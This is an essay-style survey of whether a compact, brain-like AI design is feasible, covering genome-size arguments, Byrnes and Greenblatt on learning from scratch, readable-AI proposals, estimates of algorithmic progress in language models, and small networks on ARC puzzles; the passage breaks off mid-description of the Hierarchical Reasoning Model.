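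Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because an AI could also design its own training for each new job, as long as that was quick and cheap. Byrnes answers that it often wouldn't be. To learn to run a restaurant, one of today's systems might need thousands of files from successful owners or a simulated restaurant to practice in, while human owners start without either.

### What the size of the genome can show

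The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits, and the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

A list of the brain's connections would be some 600,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so naming one takes 37 bits, and naming the target of each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 460 terabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in a 2019 paper. A blog post about it, *Machine learning and the need for innate foundations* (2019), adds that a genome could plausibly list the whole wiring of a simple worm. *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses, would need a list of about 8 kilobytes, and its genome holds 25 megabytes. A human genome can only contain rules for growing the wiring, which suggests that the same circuits repeat many times.

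This means evolution can't have chosen each of the brain's connections separately, but it doesn't show that the rules are simple. At 40 characters a line, the genome's 775 megabytes would be about 19 million lines of code, while a plain transformer takes a few hundred. The brain's share must be smaller, since much of the genome has no known function and much of the rest builds other organs. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put it at a single megabyte, or about 25,000 lines, but gave no derivation. So the rules could be anywhere from the length of a modest program to that of an operating system.

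Counting genes gives a rough idea of how many specific things evolution could design. A contributor to the forum discussion *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* uses a figure of about 25,000 for the brain and body together. One of those things is an inborn connection that makes a malnourished body burn less energy keeping warm.

Byte counts can also mislead because a short instruction can do a lot if it acts on something complicated. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, another forum post, suggests that DNA could encode changes to an already completed brain by copying, merging and shuffling its parts. Similarly, a few lines in a high-level programming language can do a lot because they call functions that other people have already written.

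A short description may still be hard to understand. The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger says in a Brain Inspired podcast interview (*BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*) that very little information is enough to grow a brain, but that nobody can predict the result from that information without growing the brain.

Some neuroscientists reject the comparison with software. Romain Brette, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt*, disputes that evolution programs brains. A programmable system has parts that can change arbitrarily to serve some goal, and he asks who or what would make those changes in a brain. This objection doesn't affect the genome's byte count, which only limits how many different designs the genome can distinguish. But a cell needs a great deal of chemistry to read DNA, and a programmer would have to replace whatever that chemistry contributes.

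### How much evolution supplied in advance

Zador concludes from the genome that animals rely mainly on inborn structure, while AI relies mainly on learning. Byrnes rejects this conclusion. Zador states in his slides that animal learning is no better than machine learning. He says in an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, that people learn language easily because they are born with circuits ready for it. If he is right, children need so little data because they inherit structure that evolution produced. A compact design would then have to copy that structure or spend computation recreating it.

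Evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained LLM weight by weight. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 450 times the size of the genome. But evolution could have passed on a compressed version. Zador, Alexei Koulakov and two colleagues tested this idea with an algorithm in which a small network generates the connection strengths of a much larger one. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the large network recognized images almost as well as leading AI systems before it had any training of its own, and it also played *Space Invaders* respectably. The researchers first had to optimize the small network, much as evolution shaped the genome, but the experiment shows that a short description can contain a lot of ready-made ability.

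Byrnes replies by distinguishing the parts of the brain that learn from scratch from those that work from birth. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AGI that he revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its signals are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones. The cortex and the striatum, a region beneath it, make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum at the back another 10%. In his account, these regions have inborn learning rules and an inborn wiring plan, but no inborn knowledge. The brainstem and the hypothalamus work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Byrnes can therefore accept that plenty of behavior is inborn, and he criticizes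 Zador's 2019 paper for treating the whole brain as one thing.

He offers several kinds of evidence, including a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph claim that the cortex does not control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

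The wiring of granule cells seems better evidence to me than the baby studies would be alone.

These tiny neurons mix incoming signals in many combinations, and the cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. Each one appears to receive its input at random from the signals nearby, and the corresponding wiring differs even between genetically identical fruit flies. If the mixture is random, evolution can't have prepared the next layer of neurons for it, so that layer has to learn. Byrnes says he is not sure that the same holds in vertebrates.

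Many researchers disagree with Byrnes, including evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think the cortex contains inborn modules for particular kinds of problem. Byrnes finds it hard to tell how many neuroscientists share his view, because few ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He is confident in it mostly because he has assumed it for years and kept finding satisfying explanations, which is hard for anyone else to check.

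Byrnes's best argument against a large inborn head start is that people have learned subjects their ancestors never encountered. An inborn feel for language or faces could have helped those ancestors, but nothing in their lives resembled quantum mechanics. Byrnes can imagine a learner getting that far from general principles, such as that things often consist of other things, but not from a pile of special-purpose tricks.

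### Whether the cortex runs one algorithm

Learning from scratch doesn't imply simplicity. Byrnes notes that the cortex could use 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still fit his definition of learning from scratch. His argument for a short core also depends on the cortex running roughly one algorithm throughout.

He feels strongly that it does. Similar tissue handles vision, sound, movement, language and planning, much as engineers can train transformers on text, images or music. The number of layers also changes gradually between regions, from three in the simplest to six in most of the cortex. If three-layer and six-layer regions ran unrelated algorithms, the tissue in between would have to run a useful mixture of the two, and most pairs of algorithms have no useful mixture. He concludes that a researcher who understood one area in detail would be well on the way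 to understanding all of them.

Parts of the cortex do differ, however. Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas in 2016, and layer thickness and neuron shape vary. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) emphasizes the brain's many cell types and complicated networks. Some of that variety lies outside the cortex. The contributor who counted genes estimates that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds or low thousands of specialized cell groups. Byrnes compares the variation within the cortex to different settings of one algorithm. He adds that researchers could copy the settings from published neuroscience, and that people don't need all of them, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and some adults hold down jobs without a cerebellum.

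Nobody can say whether two cortical areas differ in their settings or in something deeper until someone knows the algorithm. Byrnes also lists the brainstem and hypothalamus as a separate reverse-engineering task, so a uniform cortex would make only part of the design short.

### Evolution works in small steps

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps, or at least does little harm, so a complicated brain algorithm should consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. The commenter supposed there were 20, which the genome has room for, and suggested that the six layers of the cortex could easily account for six of them. Researchers might then have to make 20 hard discoveries, each producing a somewhat smarter AI. The commenter conceded that a single innovation might still provide most of the benefit.

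Someone else pointed out that people copying the brain needn't make discoveries in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. The rat brain might also already contain all the important ideas. If so, the genetic changes between rats and people mostly allowed the brain to grow, for example by supplying it with more blood, and a programmer could get the same result by changing one number and buying more chips.

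The rat hypothesis fits the short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees to people. If it is true, the core is old and probably short, but much of the difference between a rat and a physicist comes from scale, which is not what most people hope for from a compact design.

### LLMs have a short core too

Greenblatt replies to Byrnes that a simple core doesn't make the finished algorithm quick to produce. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey most of the core of modern LLMs, yet getting LLMs to their present level took many years of research. The history in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* supports him. It lists about half a dozen landmarks, from neural networks in the 1950s and the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to deep learning, the transformer, chatbots trained on human ratings, and models that reason at length in 2024. These ideas would fit in a short book, but finding them and making them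 work took about seventy years.

Greenblatt also thinks the brain is much more complicated than an LLM, even if we count only the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. He expects that a brain stripped down to the complexity of an LLM's core would perform far worse.

Byrnes answers that people easily overstate the brain's complexity. He also expects researchers to work through the details quickly once they understand the main idea, because neuroscientists have already published something like 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Greenblatt considers this possible but unlikely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), in which Byrnes returns to the disagreement, argues that the familiar story of many small improvements to LLMs is somewhat misleading. Where the story is true, Byrnes attributes it to LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, a dependence he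 argues a brain-like system would not share.

The 100,000 papers haven't yet produced even the broad outline, so they are weak evidence of how fast the details would follow. Greenblatt's comparison is only one case, but it does show that a 30-page core can still take decades of work, and Byrnes agrees about the discovery itself. He grants that it is rare for a valuable technology to arrive through a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made many years earlier, but offers wheeled suitcases and Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference as ideas that look simple only in hindsight. Their remaining dispute is about how much work comes after the first impressive results, which affects the speed of takeoff.

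Another objection is that researchers have already found the simple algorithm. One commenter noted that several network designs with quite different structures, such as Mamba and RWKV, match transformers without clearly beating them. This might mean that the details of a design matter little and that deep learning with enough computation is all that is needed. Another commenter replied that designs from the same tradition could share the same limitation. Neither observation can settle the question, because all of these designs learn by the same basic method.

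### Reading the rule and reading what it has learned

If Byrnes is right and someone publishes the brain's learning algorithm in 30 pages, people could read the learning rule, but that alone would not let them read what a system had learned with it.

Ordinary neural networks already have this property. The rule for adjusting their weights fits on one line and contains none of the facts about chemistry or French that the trained weights encode.

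The same would be true of a brain-like system. Byrnes estimates that an adult brain stores at most 10 to 100 gigabytes. Even if all 775 megabytes of the genome described the brain, they would make up less than 8% of the lower figure and less than 1% of the higher one. The rest of what the brain stores comes from experience, so reading the genome could not reveal it.

This matters when giving such a system a goal. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes uses the example of an AI meant to cure Alzheimer's disease. The programmer would have to connect its motivation to the concept of Alzheimer's, but that concept would be somewhere in a vast unlabeled structure, and early in training it wouldn't exist yet. A similar obstacle arose in evolution. Wanting many descendants would have been useful, but a genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent the idea of a descendant.

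Byrnes doesn't expect people to solve this by inspecting the system. Some of what it knows might be hard to describe, like the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charming. Careful study might explain one piece of its knowledge, but there would be millions. The system would also keep learning, so an explanation could be out of date by the time someone finished it. And a company that kept pausing its AI for inspection might lose to one that didn't.

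### Designs meant to be readable throughout

Some researchers want what a system learns to be readable too. One approach is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples. The result is code, which a person can read, test and correct.

A hallway light with three switches shows the difference. Flipping any switch changes the light, so it is on whenever an odd number of switches are up. There are eight possible settings to learn from. Program synthesis might return this:

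`sum(switches) % 2 == 1`

The code counts the switches that are up and checks whether the count is odd. A small neural network can do the same with three internal units. If *s* switches are up, the units compute max(0, *s*), max(0, *s* − 1) and max(0, *s* − 2), and the output is the first, minus twice the second, plus twice the third.

| Switches up | max(0, *s*) | max(0, *s* − 1) | max(0, *s* − 2) | Output |
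|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (on) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 (off) |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 (on) |

The program and the network are both correct on all eight settings. The network needs 16 numbers, counting weights and constants, and the idea of odd or even isn't stated anywhere in them. These numbers were chosen by hand and are unusually tidy. Training would probably produce messier ones, because multiplying everything going into a unit by 1.37 and dividing its effect on the output by 1.37 leaves the behavior exactly the same. If an electrician adds a fourth switch, the program still works, but the network, given a fourth input of the same kind, outputs 2 when all four switches are up, which isn't a valid answer.

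Programs are much harder to find, however. With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, there are 64 million sequences of six symbols, roughly the length of the light-switch program. A computer that tests a million sequences a second could try them all in about a minute, but it would need 130 years for sequences of twelve symbols. Training a network avoids this search because it can improve every weight a little at a time, whereas changing one symbol in a program usually breaks it. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea to combine the two methods, using deep learning to guide the search for programs.

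Other proposals make only certain parts of a system readable. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has proposed that people write an explicit mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify what counts as safe. An AI would then have to supply a proof that its plan is safe, which would be checked against the model. The AI could remain opaque, since people would rely on the model and the proof. In 2023 the company Conjecture proposed "cognitive emulation", building AI that reasons in steps a person could follow and relies as little as possible on opaque networks. With either approach, someone still has to build the readable part, which is hard if it has to cover much of the world.

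Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, wants to automate that work. His *Research Agenda* (2025) describes a world-model, a body of knowledge about how things work, that would have no goals of its own. People would look things up in it, such as how to make AI safe. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which is difficult but something people know how to do.

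Ruthenis's method is compression. The shortest description of a large body of data has to exploit the data's regularities, because stating the same fact twice would make it longer. He would measure length in a language people can read, such as Python. A neural network would then count as a very long description, because every weight would have to appear in it. If the shortest description used unfamiliar concepts, it would have to define them first, and he expects the shortest definitions to build on one another in small steps that a reader could follow.

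Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is learning high-level concepts from low-level data, such as the concept of a cell from the positions of its molecules. He considers the theory for this well developed. The second is recognizing a familiar concept in a new form, which he thinks he understands but has not formalized. The third is sorting raw data into suitable sets of examples, and he had only preliminary ideas about how a system could do this. In 2025 he guessed that the whole program would take three to five years. On his forum profile, he lists it as his current work and asks for more funders.

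Shortness and readability can conflict, as they do when programmers compete to write the shortest possible code. Ruthenis expects some conflict and hopes that practical adjustments will deal with it. The search is a bigger problem, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data. His method therefore works only if the real world is unusually easy to model, and he argues that it is, because people model it with reasonable effort. He also accepts that searching directly through readable structures has failed in the past, and wants a process that produces readable output, however the process itself works. Nobody has built one, and he acknowledges that a process powerful enough to do the job might itself be dangerous.

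### Whether something so large could be readable

The most common objection to all of these projects is that knowledge of the world is too big and messy to write down. Cyc's programmers spent decades trying and never came close to finishing. A readable system would need to hold at least as much as a person knows.

Size alone is a smaller obstacle to reading than it seems. Byrnes's first estimate of the most an adult brain stores is ten gigabytes. One person reading that much plain text at 250 words a minute in ordinary working hours would need about 55 years, and a hundred people could do it in seven months. Understanding it would take longer, but people can check one encyclopedia article without reading the rest. Engineers can likewise repair software projects with tens of millions of lines because each part depends on only a few others. Whether people could understand the system piece by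 piece depends on whether knowledge of the world divides up in the same way.

Ruthenis thinks it does, because people can reason about it even though they can hold only a few things in mind at once. They understand a body through its organs and an organ through its cells, or an economy through its companies, and at each level they can ignore most of what happens below. He takes this as proof that a readable model of the world can exist, since each person already has one they can read.

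People can't read all of it, though. Almost no one can write down how they recognize a friend's face, for example. Ruthenis admits in a footnote that some parts of a person's model may be open only to intuition, but says that a model as understandable as our own would be good enough. That may be true for physics or medicine, where people have already written much of what they know in textbooks, but it is less convincing for Byrnes's salesperson. If skills like that have no short description, a network's long list of weights may be the shortest one, and a method that rewards shortness would then not replace it with readable code.

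## How much past progress came from better algorithms

Training a model to a given level of skill takes far less computation than it did ten years ago. If that trend lasted long enough, a compact design could arrive without a new paradigm, because today's methods would need so little computation. Whether this is realistic depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and estimates range from about 30% a year to sixtyfold a year. The range is this wide partly because people count different things as algorithms. The rate also depends on the size of the training run, which most early estimates ignored.

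### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare two training methods, researchers ask how many times more computation the old one needs to match the new one. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict text as well as the new method does with 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

Some algorithmic improvements give the same efficiency gain however much computation goes into training, while the gain from others depends on the amount. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an example of each. A scale-independent improvement might double efficiency at both 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so one small test is enough to measure the gain. A scale-dependent improvement might double efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but multiply it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. Most of that benefit goes to whoever can afford the largest training runs, while someone hoping to do without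 them gets only the factor of two.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next fragment of text, and started from a formula that relates the loss *L* to the number of weights *N* and the amount of training text *D*:

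*L* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed factors. In their best fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

The total gain at this rate would be about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The computation used in training runs grew about a millionfold over the same nine years, so even on this estimate it contributed more than better algorithms did. Later papers usually quote the algorithmic gain for 2012–2023, the period the data covers.

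Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain as large as the 22,000 figure anywhere in their data, and they warned that it was not compelling evidence that anyone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one. Their method could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text. They also assumed that a year's progress helps small and large training runs equally. Versions of their formula without that assumption fitted almost as well, so they could not tell from the data whether it was true.

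Whitfill (2025) raised a different problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers with more data may also have better methods, and a statistical fit can easily confuse the two. Using experiments that avoid this problem by holding the algorithm fixed as a check, Whitfill made a first-pass estimate that the rate of progress is overstated about ninefold. A halving time of eight months would then become six years.

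### Testing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain in experiments called ablations. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

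| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms the output of each unit | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | Marks where each fragment stands in the text | 1.44 |
| Normalization | Keeps signals between layers at a similar size | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | Turns measured errors into changes to the weights | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of those changes during training | Under 1.05 |

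The improvements helped less in combination than their separate gains implied. If those gains multiplied, going back to the older version of everything except the optimizer would have made the model 3.55 times less efficient, but it made the model only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did alongside other components from its time, which would mean that swapping components one by one exaggerates what each newer version adds.

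They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a leading design for text before 2017. An LSTM processes text one fragment at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer has direct access to every earlier fragment. At this small scale, the transformer and its later refinements together gave a gain of 7.9.

Some improvements were too hard to test in small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which send each fragment of text through only part of the network, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into fragments. All the improvements together give a factor of about 76, which is about 290 times smaller than the 22,000 they were trying to explain.

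### Gains that grow with the training run

Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 million weights and up, reaching 29 million for the largest transformer. No model can reach zero loss because text is partly unpredictable, and they estimate the minimum at 1.9. By their fitted curves, ten times more computation removes about 19% of a transformer's loss above that minimum but only 14% of an LSTM's, so the transformer's advantage widens as training runs grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. They extrapolate this ratio to 77 for training runs of the size common in 2017.

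A transformer with older components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one. The later refinements therefore gave about the same small benefit regardless of scale, at least within the range tested.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computation for a bigger network. Under their rule, ten times more computation meant about 5.4 times more weights but only 1.9 times more text. The Chinchilla result of 2022 showed that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. Kaplan's rule came from small models, where the mistake hardly matters. A formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain from the correction of a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵. But they don't know how many developers followed the old rule.

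The table below shows the gains up to 2023 for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, taken from the latest revision of the paper. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each one's share of the total orders of magnitude.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-independent improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
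| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data, better ways of splitting text and many small improvements might explain the difference, as might an error in the extrapolation.

### How far the extrapolation can go

The first version of the paper had slightly different numbers. As Forethought reports them, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. The gain thus grew by a factor of 4.67 while computation grew by a factor of 100. If it keeps growing by the same factor for every hundredfold increase, it follows a power law:

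gain ≈ 28 × (*C* / 10¹⁷)^0.33

Here *C* is the training computation. The gain would be about 130 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 610 at 10²¹, 2,800 at 10²³ and 13,000 at 10²⁵, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The 13,000 figure is calculated from two points, and nobody has measured it.

The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the two points used. Epoch AI's newsletter quotes the same version of the paper as finding a gain of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those points give a steeper curve that reaches about 93,000 at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues tested their own extrapolation by raising and lowering the difference between the two designs' exponents by 25%. Their total of 3,360 rose to 35,860 or fell to 485, even though they kept the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they had data.

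The LSTM might also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that one optimizer looked much worse than another for transformers until someone found better settings for it. A well-tuned LSTM might scale better than the one they tested.

The totals have also changed a lot between versions. In the version for the ICML 2026 conference, Gundlach and colleagues put the total up to 2023 at 6,930, about twice the latest figure. The first version went up to 2025 and a training run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, attributed 91% of the gains in that version to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. That share has stayed near 90% across versions, which makes it more believable than any of the totals.

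### Progress with computation held fixed

Forethought uses the first version to estimate how much efficiency would have risen if training runs had not grown. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path developers actually took, doubling about every 7 months. With computation held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Even the slower rate comes mostly from one change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. On the power law above, that switch gives a gain of about 60-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else in those eight years. Forethought thinks the true dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed 2-fold gain, but in other experiments the gain was 7-fold or even 20-fold, and it grew with computation.

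Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then only trains larger ones each year. The algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer, where the gain is fixed at 2. If much of the measured progress arose this way, people forecasting AI-driven research have credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and a cap on training runs might remain effective for longer than people have assumed.

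### Why other estimates are higher

Most other recent estimates are at least as high as Ho and colleagues' threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In a 2025 paper, Ho and other researchers estimated sixfold, with an interval from twofold to 50-fold.

The highest estimate is for what Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls catch-up progress, the fall in the training computation needed to reach a capability level that an earlier model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them. The median slope was a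 16-fold fall per year, and an average using weights he chose by judgment was about 60-fold. For the following year he expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its performance, partly because of distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training computation. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge improvement in efficiency. Distillation is a poor way to replace large networks because it requires training one first.

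Trend lines fitted to only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training computation. If that pace held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho now guesses that progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. Unlike his 2024 paper, this guess covers later stages of training, such as training models to reason. He is uneasy about the rate because it implies that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. He thinks scale dependence explains part of this and better data explains much of the rest. Scale dependence can't easily explain why models continued to improve over the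 past year without much growth in training computation.

### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure data's contribution directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

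The newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection draws on the whole web, and its makers used a trained filter to select text that improves a model's performance. Both changes together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

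Careful data selection may matter less in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that it helps a small model a lot because the model has little capacity to spare, while a large one can still benefit from messy text. They also think the newer recipes are valuable mainly because they keep very large training runs stable and affordable. Most of that benefit would not show up in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

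Selection has a limit as well, since most of these collections are drawn from the same archive of web pages. Better text reduces the compute needed for training but doesn't improve the learning algorithm. A child learns to talk from ordinary conversation that no one has filtered, so curated data doesn't bring LLMs closer to whatever the brain does.

### Byrnes's account and the price of matching GPT-2

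Byrnes arrives at a similar picture in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, relying heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. He thinks the transformer made a huge difference, and that everything done to the core learning algorithm since 2018 adds up to less than tenfold, or around 30% a year. He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories:

- Some innovations allow models to work with much longer texts. He considers these important but can't put a number on them.
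- Engineers adapt software to particular chips. This might make a hasty first version 20 times faster, but it has a ceiling, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data includes expert writing, filtered text and distillation.
- Training on human ratings, training to reason and handling images give models new abilities, and he doesn't think efficiency is a useful measure of them.

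Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes finds even 3,000-fold implausible and suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back up. The company might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, and an outsider who also counts all the new chips would count the same gain twice. Byrnes adds that he has never trained an LLM and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone.

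He checked his account against nanochat, a small LLM by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years and so halved about every nine months, which at first sight confirms the fast estimates. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
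|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Software better adapted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

He chose these factors to show that his account could fit, and did not measure them. But an experiment Patel and Han published seven months later gave 3.7 for recipes and 12 for data, reasonably close to his 5 and 8. On his breakdown, the learning algorithm itself improved by about 26% a year.

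### From steady progress to a compact design

The largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 500 times the middle estimate for a human lifetime and 25,000 times what Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need. From each rate of progress, we can calculate how long it would take to reduce the compute needed for an equally good model by those factors.

| Improvement per year | Basis | Years for 500-fold | Years for 25,000-fold |
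|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes, core learning algorithm | 24 | 39 |
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, recipes and data in small models | 14 | 22 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 times | Ho's later guess, all training | 3 | 4 |
| 60 times | Scher, catch-up progress | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The faster rates are the least relevant to a compact design. They include distillation, which needs a large model to copy, and probably gains that shrink as training runs get smaller. The slower rates are closer to what someone without a data center could expect, and they imply decades of work, or at least more than ten years. Even then, the result would only be a version of today's LLMs that takes less compute to train, and it would still need far more text than a person does. Steady improvement therefore seems unlikely to produce a compact design soon.

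These rates are weak evidence about a different paradigm. Someone who measured yearly refinements to LSTMs in 2016 could not have predicted the transformer from them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of small refinements, and that future gains may also depend on new architectures.

The transformer, however, is not an encouraging precedent for a compact design. Its advantage is modest in small training runs and enormous in large ones, so it most helped the people with the most computation. A compact design would have to work very well at small scale, which should make it easier to notice, since anyone with a few chips could test it. Researchers have already run many small experiments, and these are mild evidence that no simple variation on current methods would produce such a design. They are weaker evidence against a learning method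 that nobody has thought of trying.

Byrnes goes further and takes the history of LLMs as evidence for a sudden change. He describes two schools of thought. According to the first, which he loosely associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, people who try something new in machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware. According to the second, getting from a first working version to an efficient one takes thousands of person-years of small discoveries, which together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude. If the core algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, despite all the money and talent involved, the first school looks right. A new paradigm might then get close to its best possible efficiency soon after someone finds the main idea, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AGI.

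He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence, and notes that other cases might look different. One such case is image recognition, where Ho and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019 without a change of paradigm. Byrnes supposes that LLM researchers have found few large improvements because few remain, but the remaining ones may instead be hard to find. The Chinchilla correction, for example, required no new idea but took two years, because the mistake only became expensive in training runs that few people could afford. Byrnes answers that a brain-like method would be cheap enough to test at full size, so his argument for a sudden change depends on the new paradigm being compact from the start.

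## What small systems have achieved and who is trying to go further

In 2025 two very small networks beat several large language models on visual puzzles that people find easy. They are the closest thing so far to a working example of a compact design, and other researchers soon analyzed both to find out what produced their scores.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1 and the much harder ARC-AGI-2, two tests run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 by 30 cells. It gets two tries, and every cell has to be right.

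### Refining an answer in loops

An LLM writes its answer one fragment at a time, so one wrong fragment can spoil the whole. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a network that produces an entire answer grid at once and then revises it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights, split between a fast module and a slow one. Each module keeps a memory, which is a long list of numbers. If *x* is the question in numerical form, one pass goes like this:

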